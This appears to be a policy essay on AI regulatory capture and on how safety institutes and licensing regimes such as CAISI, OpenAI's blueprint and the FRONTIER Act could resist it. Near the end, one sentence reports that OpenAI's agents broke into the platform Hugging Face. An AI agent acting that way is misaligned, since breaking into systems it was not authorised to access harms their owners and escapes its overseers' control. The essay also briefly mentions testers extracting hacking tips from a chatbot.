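Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), tried to count signs of influence in news coverage. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, private meetings, revolving-door jobs, hype and disregard for existing laws, and looked for them in 100 articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

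Two members of the team read each article separately, chose labels from the list and copied out the passages that supported them. Their labels matched exactly for only 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none.

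That count does not measure how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure this. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The list also covers conduct outside Carpenter and Moss's definition. For example, a company that ignores copyright law counts as an instance even if no regulator has given way to it. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics and arguments. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

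In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined public comments to federal agencies, the route that concerned Wagner. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence. If companies were doing this, their comments should have cited more evidence than other people's, but after adjusting for length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and relied more on laws and government documents. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had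 not yet passed peer review.

This is good evidence against one simple version of the theory, but Wagner was also concerned about the volume of material and the threat of lawsuits. Tran and colleagues excluded reports and articles attached to comments, which could be a large part of that volume. Their method also could not detect influence through private meetings. The June order directed officials to design the testing framework with AI developers, and Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Public comments would reveal little about who influenced a framework made this way.

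Companies and investors also tried to influence the congressional elections of November 2026. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Birhane and colleagues report pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured AI safety did well.

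AI companies' political spending could do harm even when it fails to win elections. Gordon and Hafer's study of nuclear plants suggests that companies can also use such spending to warn an agency how hard they will fight. Nobody has yet tested whether AI companies that spend more face less scrutiny.

### Does any of this show capture?

Three decisions from June 2026 deserve a closer look under Carpenter and Moss's test.

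| Decision | Did policy shift toward industry? | Evidence of industry's part |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening early government access from 90 days to 30 | Yes, compared with the draft | Some industry officials had wanted 14 days |
| Pausing CAISI's public reports | Possibly, because companies avoid published criticism | None reported, and OpenAI has asked for more support for CAISI |
| Restricting Anthropic's models | No for Anthropic, though rivals may have gained | Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic, but no evidence links them to the decision |

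The shorter access period comes closest to passing. The industry wanted less time, and the government cut the period from 90 days to 30. But the 90-day period appeared only in a draft, so the final order still gave the government more early access than it had under any earlier order. It is also unclear whether 30 days is too short, because nobody has shown how long proper testing takes. The White House may have had its own reasons for the change.

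Europe has a similar possible case of capture. Companies helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose models under the AI Act, and Birhane and colleagues report that it became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. The successive drafts could show a shift in policy, but proving capture would also require evidence linking the changes to the companies' requests and showing that the earlier versions served the public better.

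People also disagree about what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. Regulators would be easier to judge against a narrower standard. For example, if the government adopted a safety limit and then let a company exceed it without good reason, critics could show a failure without settling every disagreement about AI policy.

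Most of the records needed for such a test are secret. Outsiders would need the June framework, notes of officials' meetings with companies, the reasons for each decision and a comparison of how officials treated models with similar results. The test also requires a repeated pattern, and most of these arrangements are too new to have produced one. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that capture has not happened.

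### Could safety rules serve the leading labs?

Some critics of regulation think the greater danger is that safety rules will protect the largest companies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established firms, which are organised enough to shape them. Lawmakers also have to guess how the technology will develop. Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws, such as those on fraud, contracts and compensation for injury, which apply equally to new and established companies.

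AT&T's protective devices are a good example of this danger, but the argument is stronger against some rules than others. A costly licence could keep a small developer out of the market, whereas California's law places its main duties on the largest developers. General law also applies mostly after someone has been harmed. That may be too late if a model helps criminals attack a hospital's computers, and a court may struggle to trace the damage to one company's decision.

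Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of several accusations of capture, including some by Andreessen Horowitz, which has since backed the campaign for industry-friendly policies. An investor that wants weaker rules has a reason to describe strict ones as favoring the leading labs. The accusation could still be correct, so it needs the same evidence as any other claim of capture. If it is wrong, acting on it would weaken regulation, just as corrosive capture does.

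### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments can also use their power over AI companies for purposes unrelated to safety. Anthropic asked for assurances that the American military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

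Courts have disagreed about whether the government's conduct was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

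This is close to the opposite of capture, since the government was trying to make a company change its terms. OpenAI may have benefited, but that would be capture only if OpenAI helped cause the outcome. The dispute matters for safety oversight because the same government decides which models to restrict. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought in June that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

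Coercion can also lead to favouritism. If approval depends on officials' goodwill, companies have a reason to offer political support or avoid public criticism. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It gives no evidence that this has happened, and it concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government has not published its criteria, so neither Anthropic nor the public can check whether it would have treated another company with an equally dangerous model the same way.

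## How could an AI safety institute resist capture?

A safety institute that tests and reports on AI models but does not license them would be hardest to capture if it had a legal right of access, a secure budget and control over what it publishes. CAISI, the American institute, currently has none of these. The closest precedent is the Massachusetts railroad board of 1869. Its lack of formal power gave companies less reason to corrupt it, but also let a railroad ignore its advice about the West Roxbury bridge. Likewise, protecting a safety institute from capture can keep its findings honest, but labs could still ignore them.

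### Access to the models

Since May 2026, all five major American labs have given CAISI voluntary access to unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. The three newest agreements also let CAISI test models after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). Without such versions, testers can learn how well a model refuses dangerous requests, but not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

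The British institute also depends on agreements. Railroad accident reporting supports replacing those agreements with a legal duty, since the companies reported far more injuries after a stricter law took effect in 1910.

Labs might become more guarded with testers the law forced on them, and every extra copy of an unreleased model is another that thieves could steal. A right of access is also of little use to an institute without experts, as George Stoneman found when he tried to read the Southern Pacific's books. The right should cover discarded test results as well as the model itself, because a company can mislead a regulator by choosing which results to submit, as Chubu did in Japan.

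### Money

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Of this, $10 million comes from regular congressional funding and the rest from a government loan spread over two years. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI. Lawmakers tried to get closer to that figure in a narrower bill, but a House budget rule capped funding at $20 million.

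A bigger budget does not protect an institute if someone can cut its funding over an unwelcome finding. California's utility commission had its own income from customers' bills, but the governor's finance director still controlled its spending. The Federal Reserve has a safer arrangement. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) points out that the American central bank is funded by interest on government securities it owns.

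An AI institute has no such income, but Congress could charge the labs a fee set by a formula and pay it into a central fund like the one that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes something similar for private auditors, whom a federal clearinghouse would accredit and assign to labs. But its industry fee would be optional, so a lab that disliked its auditors might stop paying. A compulsory fee avoids this problem but weakens democratic control, because Congress would have one less way to correct the institute if it came to favour the labs. Funding fixed for several years at a time seems a reasonable compromise.

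### Staff

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work at the labs, which pay far more than a government does. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* therefore recommends special hiring powers and competitive pay. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), makes a similar recommendation and suggests that AI researchers serve temporary "tours of duty" in government.

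Khan (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a detailed critique of the blueprint under the same title. She thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable, so she wants conflict-of-interest rules, cooling-off periods and a bar on staff judging matters they have a stake in. OpenAI's blueprint mentions none of these. Temporary tours make the problem worse, because a tester who expects to return to a lab next year has a reason not to offend it.

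The Ohio case suggests checking recruits' existing financial ties as carefully as the jobs they take afterward, since FirstEnergy paid Samuel Randazzo before he took office. A tester who still owns shares in a former employer has a similar conflict, and should sell them or stay out of that lab's evaluations. But strict rules shrink an already small pool of recruits, and there is too little quantitative evidence on cooling-off periods to show that long ones are worth losing recruits over.

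The British institute has roughly 100 employees, some of them from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). One of its senior testers, a Harvard-trained computer scientist named Davies, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. Some specialists will evidently accept lower pay to do this work, but fewer may do so if politicians can dismiss them at will. Transformer attributes the abrupt removal of CAISI's director in April partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where the director used to work.

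### Publication

The Massachusetts board's power came mostly from publicity, and CAISI lost that tool when officials halted its public reports in June 2026. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. The same month, the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, as Senator Ron Wyden (2026) complained in a letter to the commerce secretary. Wyden was mainly worried about census and economic data, but he also named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

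British testers share their findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The testers recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That gives the British findings some publicity, but the labs write these documents and can choose what to include.

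Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. A law could require the institute to publish its main conclusions by a fixed date but let it withhold technical details until the lab had fixed the problem. The institute's director, rather than the lab or a minister, should decide what to withhold. A legislative committee could receive the full version and check that the cuts were justified.

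### Tests and computing power

An institute that runs the industry's tests may reach the industry's conclusions even if nobody pressures it. Japan's nuclear regulator took this risk with its method for estimating tsunamis. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's plan for measuring recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process by which AI speeds up its own development. CAISI would write the tests, but with the labs' collaboration and measurements. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," Khan writes. She accepts that the institute needs the labs' expertise, and recommends published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body.

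American practice is mixed. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a platform in July that grades models on exclusive data. Exclusive data makes it harder for a lab to train a model on the answers. In October the private company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, FedScoop, 2026). Scale also sells data services to AI developers, so CAISI should do its own check of the test before relying on it.

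The British AI Security Institute published dozens of its tests in November 2024 and offered rewards for new ones. Outsiders can find the flaws in a public test, but labs can also train their models to pass it. An institute could get most of the benefit of outside scrutiny, and prevent most of this training, by publishing its methods and some sample questions while keeping the other questions secret.

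Testers also need computers that the labs do not control, because a lab that hosts an evaluation may be able to see what the testers are looking for. OpenAI proposes giving CAISI access to classified computing facilities. Khan notes that running a finished model costs little compared with training one, so the larger expenses would be expert staff and secure facilities.

### Challenges to a finding

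A regulatory hearing gives watchdog groups a chance to change a decision when the regulator has sided with the industry, as Laffont and Tirole argue in another paper. Hearings help more when the watchdogs are effective, but a company can weaken them, as FirstEnergy did by paying an opponent's lawyer.

Outsiders also cannot challenge unpublished documents, such as the government's framework for testing models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

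A lab needs a way to challenge findings, since a mistaken one could do it serious damage. But if only labs can object, the institute will mostly hear that it was too harsh. Academics, safety groups and rival developers should also be able to object, and all objections should be written and public. Wagner's work on information capture suggests limiting their length. The institute should publish its findings on time even while it considers objections, since delay alone can favour one side, as it did with AT&T's restrictions.

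### OpenAI's blueprint and the deadline

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, proposes mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to disclose the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

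Khan objects that the evaluator has no power to withhold permission. She thinks disclosure and later liability would work for most harms but not for a catastrophe, which a lawsuit cannot undo. The deadline weakens the check further, especially when CAISI is busiest.

Much would depend on staffing. Suppose that every eight weeks, each of five labs releases a model that needs evaluation, and that the law gives CAISI eight weeks to finish each evaluation. If an evaluation occupies a team of five testers for the whole period, each team can evaluate six models in a working year of 48 weeks. The labs would release 30 models in that time, so CAISI would need five teams, or 25 testers, to keep up.

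| Testers | Evaluations finished | Models released without a finished evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 15 | 18 | 12 |
| 20 | 24 | 6 |
| 25 | 30 | 0 |

The law is the same in every row. 25 testers can evaluate every model, but if the labs then hire away five of them, six models a year go untested without anyone bribing an official or changing a rule. Some models would also go untested if eight arrived at once, because 25 testers could finish only five evaluations. The number of testers needed also depends on what counts as a new model. If only half of the 30 releases differed enough from earlier versions to need a fresh evaluation, 15 testers would be enough.

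Khan suggests a limited extension in place of automatic release. This would help with a temporary rush but not with a permanent shortage, because 15 testers would still finish only 18 evaluations a year. Its main advantage is that a staff shortage at CAISI would delay the labs' own products, which gives labs a reason to support a larger budget, whereas under automatic release they gain from the shortage.

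OpenAI's deadline still addresses a real problem, because an evaluator with unlimited time could block a model by never finishing. The Federal Communications Commission took more than seven years to dismiss the Hush-A-Phone complaint. Khan agrees that there is value in not letting a single government censor stand between a company and its customers. OpenAI also proposes to ban federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier models, which would give labs that want government customers a reason to see the evaluation completed.

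OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and California's is already in force. If Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working tests and enough staff, neither the states nor CAISI would be overseeing these risks for a time. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until CAISI had met its deadlines for a year or two.

### Separating safety from promotion

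The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote the nuclear power industry and regulate its safety. An agency with both jobs has a reason to play down dangers, because a strict safety decision can make its promotional work look like a failure. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. Japan did not separate promotion from safety regulation until after the Fukushima accident.

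The split ended American regulators' official duty to promote nuclear power, but the inspector general's findings on Davis-Besse suggest that they still cared about the industry's costs and sympathized with the companies.

The National Transportation Safety Board is a closer model for an AI institute, because it investigates and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and a 1974 law separated the two. After the San Bruno pipeline explosion, the board criticised the department's pipeline agency, which would have been harder for investigators who worked for the same secretary. In 2024 the board had 437 employees, and its budget of about $145 million a year is roughly ten times CAISI's. But the board mostly studies accidents that have happened. An AI institute has to warn about harm that may never occur, so a lab can more easily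 dismiss its findings as speculation.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer. Energy has supercomputers and national security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department buys AI models and has been in a long dispute with Anthropic over how it may use them. Moving CAISI to either of these two departments could replace one conflict of interest with another, and a separate agency would avoid both.

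Separation can also reduce an institute's influence. CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, but the findings apparently had little effect on the decision. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, which probably gets the institute's findings more attention but makes it less independent. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

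American law now limits how independent an agency can be. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected Federal Trade Commission members from dismissal without cause. The decision probably also covers other commissions that can sue in federal court, issue binding rules or decide claims (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*). An institute that only tests and reports does none of these things, so Congress might still be able to protect its director. But the dissenting justices thought the ruling would apply to the Chemical Safety Board, which only investigates accidents, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Writing the duty to test and publish into law would be safer than relying on that protection, because a new director could not lawfully abandon the duty.

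### Dividing oversight

Another protection is to give more than one body the power to find problems. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who look after their own interests and may trade favours with the company they oversee. A single regulator that does all the monitoring has wide discretion to do so, and splitting the work reduces each regulator's discretion. If regulators who want a private deal offer only terms that the company would accept whatever its true situation, competition between them makes honest behaviour cheaper to secure. The result does not cover other kinds of deal.

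A simpler advantage of having two bodies is that a finding they both hold is harder to hide, which follows from the earlier inequality for an official's silence. A company that gains $500 million from hiding a finding might offer one official favours worth up to $10 million. If two bodies have the same finding, the company has to silence an official at each, and the two must share that $10 million. If one of them would refuse any offer, the other's silence is worthless to the company.

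Dividing oversight has a drawback even in theory. In a related model, Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that two regulators leave a company with less profit from its private information but also make the regulated business less efficient. In practice, the most obvious objection is duplication. If CAISI's 25 hypothetical testers were split into two groups that each tried to test every model, neither group could get through half of them. Gujarat's approach would need far fewer extra staff. A second body could repeat a random 20% of the 30 evaluations with one additional team of five.

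When two bodies share oversight, each can also leave a job to the other, as two federal agencies did with railroad workplace safety in the 1970s. To prevent this, a law should make one body responsible for each evaluation and have the other only check it.

Britain and the United States already have the beginnings of such a system. Their institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release in 2024, and they have agreed to share research and testing. Neither government can silence the other's institute, so the British could keep publishing after CAISI stopped. But the British institute also needs the labs' consent to test their models, and an American administration that wanted less scrutiny could press the labs to withdraw it.

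## How could AI licensing avoid serving the leading labs?

AI licensing could serve the leading labs in two ways. A licence with expensive paperwork could keep out new competitors, and one with a weak safety test could let a lab reassure its customers, and perhaps a court, about a model that nobody had tested properly. A single licence can do both. The main American proposals of 2026 guard better against the first danger than the second, because they spare small developers but mostly let large ones choose their own assessors.

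### From Altman's testimony to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Congress did not create the agency, and the states chose disclosure rules instead of licences. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of bills up to June 2026, the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what the industry already did became law. That could be a sign of corrosive capture, but legislators may also have copied existing practice because they knew companies could follow it.

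In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models much as the government regulates aircraft. Third parties would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, likened this to a department of motor vehicles for AI. Amodei replied that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Since Anthropic's statements about its own motives can't settle whether its proposals would serve the leading labs, policymakers can check who would gain from them.

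The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties increase with a developer's size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
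| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI | Publish a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register annually and pay a fee |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act would license those who assess AI models, not the models themselves. To register, a developer would file details of its ownership and contacts, without having to pass a safety test. The commerce secretary could still suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

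Other proposals would create a new agency. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency in September, according to Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). In December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) called for an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. An agency responsible for competition would have a reason to notice when a safety rule shut out newcomers. It would also deal with many technology companies, so it might depend less on a few labs than the Interstate Commerce Commission did on the railroads.

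Dean Ball, the critic of the June executive order, expects groups other than the leading labs to lobby a central regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would press it to slow AI down or make it less useful, to protect their own work. A broad mandate gives these groups more ways to influence the agency. Congress could limit their influence by allowing the agency to refuse a model only for listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

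### Thresholds and costs

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But a fixed number becomes outdated, because smaller companies cross it as computing gets cheaper, and developers can build equally dangerous models without reaching it as training methods improve. Ball put the improvement in efficiency at about 400% a year in 2025. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need only a fifth as many a year later, and the FRONTIER Act would no longer cover it. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt small companies but not cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

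Revenue shows what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of danger. Because the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers set minimums for both revenue and spending, a lab that had spent $10 billion but sold almost nothing would escape the yearly audit. Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework avoids this gap. It would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations if they either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

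A capability threshold matches the danger most closely, but no one can know whether the rules apply to a model until someone tests it. A law could use computing power or spending to decide which models need a short screening test, then use the results to decide which need a full assessment. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly.

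Erickson objects that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can afford and a startup cannot. Suppose a large developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a small one has $100 million. Each pays $7 million for fees and outside assessments and $3 million for its own compliance staff.

| Who pays for fees and assessments | Large developer's total cost | Small developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|
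| Each developer pays its own $7 million | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | $10 million (10% of revenue) |
| Both pay into a $14 million fund in proportion to revenue | $16.9 million (0.08%) | $3.1 million (3.1%) |

The shared fund cuts the small developer's costs by more than two-thirds. The large developer pays more, but the increase is small for a company its size. Most of the small developer's remaining costs are staff costs, which simpler forms and a free practice test could reduce. The FRONTIER Act exempts developers below its "large" tier from the registration fee, but it doesn't require the fee to rise with developer size within that tier.

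Discounting the license fee for small companies lowers the barrier to entry and keeps the safety test in place. Exempting them altogether would save them more money, but it would be riskier for everyone else if one of them built a dangerous model. An exemption may also help them less than it seems to. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that a $500 million revenue threshold frees them from compliance burdens.

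### Standards, renewals and appeals

Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree, and a lab with a popular model could claim enormous benefits. Each assessor would also propose its own tests for the government to approve, so a newcomer might not know which tests it had to pass until it had hired an assessor.

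The published test that replaced AT&T's protective devices gave telephone makers a clearer target. An AI standard could similarly specify how much help a model may give someone attempting a particular attack, and apply the same limit to every developer. Writing detailed definitions takes effort, and delay can leave a law without force. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

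Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis suggested that the rules instead come from an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency. Without such laws and supervision, an AI version would leave the labs to write and enforce their own rules. The railroads' Bureau of Explosives had good reason to be strict because an explosion could destroy the railroads' own trains, but a lab would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic or a major cyberattack. A government body should write the standard, with the labs giving technical advice in public.

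A licence should also expire after a year or two, or earlier if the developer changes the model substantially. Renewal under the standard then in force would prevent established labs from keeping older models on easier terms, as American regulators allowed for old gas pipelines. But each renewal gives officials a chance to reward or punish a company, so the law should require them to renew any licence whose holder passes the published test.

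Developers already have advocates in this debate. Anthropic's framework would let them challenge a penalty through a fast court process and would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, but it offers no similar right to rivals or the public. The FRONTIER Act gives outsiders somewhat more, because state attorneys general could sue a developer for penalties and challenge its redactions to a published report, but it exempts the full reports from freedom of information requests.

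Rivals and public interest groups should be able to appeal against a decision to grant a licence as well as a refusal. The licence should normally stay in force during the appeal, unless a reviewer finds an urgent danger. Otherwise an established lab could delay a newcomer simply by appealing.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball would let several private bodies compete to do the regulator's work. He builds on a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His plan has four parts:

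1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and have shown their independence from the industry.
2. A developer may choose to join one. The body sets safety standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
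4. The commission can revoke a negligent body's licence, which removes the protection from every developer that the body certified.

Ball argues that a single agency would defer to the labs because they know more than it does, and that Congress would probably underfund it. Competing bodies could raise private money, adopt new technology faster and specialise, for example in open models that anyone can download. Competition should also keep their costs down.

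It could lower their standards too, and the fourth part of the plan is meant to prevent that. If two labs join a lenient body and one of them causes a disaster, the other also loses its protection, so both have a reason to avoid that body. The threat is strongest when each body has only a few clients. If one body certified all the leading labs, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it. The commission also might not discover the negligence until after a disaster.

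The protection from lawsuits is the most doubtful part. Ball compares AI to the telephone, noting that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company for carrying the fraudster's calls. But he also recognises that developers can often prevent misuse more efficiently than the police can, for example if someone uses a model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, and that is a reason to keep some pressure on developers. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money, so the protection would be worth most to the richest labs. If certification cost everyone about the same, a small developer might be unable to afford protection that its largest competitors had, so even a voluntary licence could favour the leading labs.

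Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, complying with federal rules would give a developer no immunity and not even a presumption in its favour. This partly answers Erickson's complaint that Amodei's September essay on slowing down ignores liability. It would also limit the damage if a regulator approved models without proper scrutiny, because a victim could still try to show in court that a licensed model was unsafe. Ball offers a compromise in which full protection covers only smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

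### Who chooses the assessor?

A government licence can exclude incompetent assessors, but a lab can still choose the most lenient one that qualifies. The FRONTIER Act would let very large developers hire any licensed assessor. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, where false reports fell sharply after a reform that, among other changes, stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities received top grades (Lorica 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*).

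The FRONTIER Act contains several protections against lenient assessors:

- An assessor must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves less room to negotiate the findings.
- It loses its licence if the models it verified prove to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.
- The government can order another assessment to check the first.
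- Congress's investigative office reports every year on whether assessors are independent of the industry.

These would help, but the assessor would still have to please the lab to keep its contract. The bill also protects assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct, so a merely careless assessor would have little to fear except losing its licence.

Anthropic's framework comes closer to the Gujarat reforms. It warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. These are options rather than requirements, and random assignment works poorly if only two or three organisations can do the job. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

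Anthropic has chosen its own evaluator. It announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Sacks, quoted by Erickson, says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". That accusation does not show that METR has softened any finding, but a lab that picks its own evaluator will always invite this suspicion, even when the evaluator is honest and has unusually good access.

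Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products for safety. Manufacturers pay for its tests, so an assessor paid by the company it inspects is not always compromised. Fire insurers backed it in its early years and had good reason to want strict tests, because they paid for fire damage. Insurers could one day play the same role for AI, but Lorica notes that they have little historical data for pricing AI risks.

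### The antitrust waiver

Labs may also try to solve safety problems together. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals can take its customers, so all may keep racing even if each would prefer to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how this argument spread after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That month, employees of several leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Fortune (2026).

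On 12 September Amodei proposed that the major labs slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

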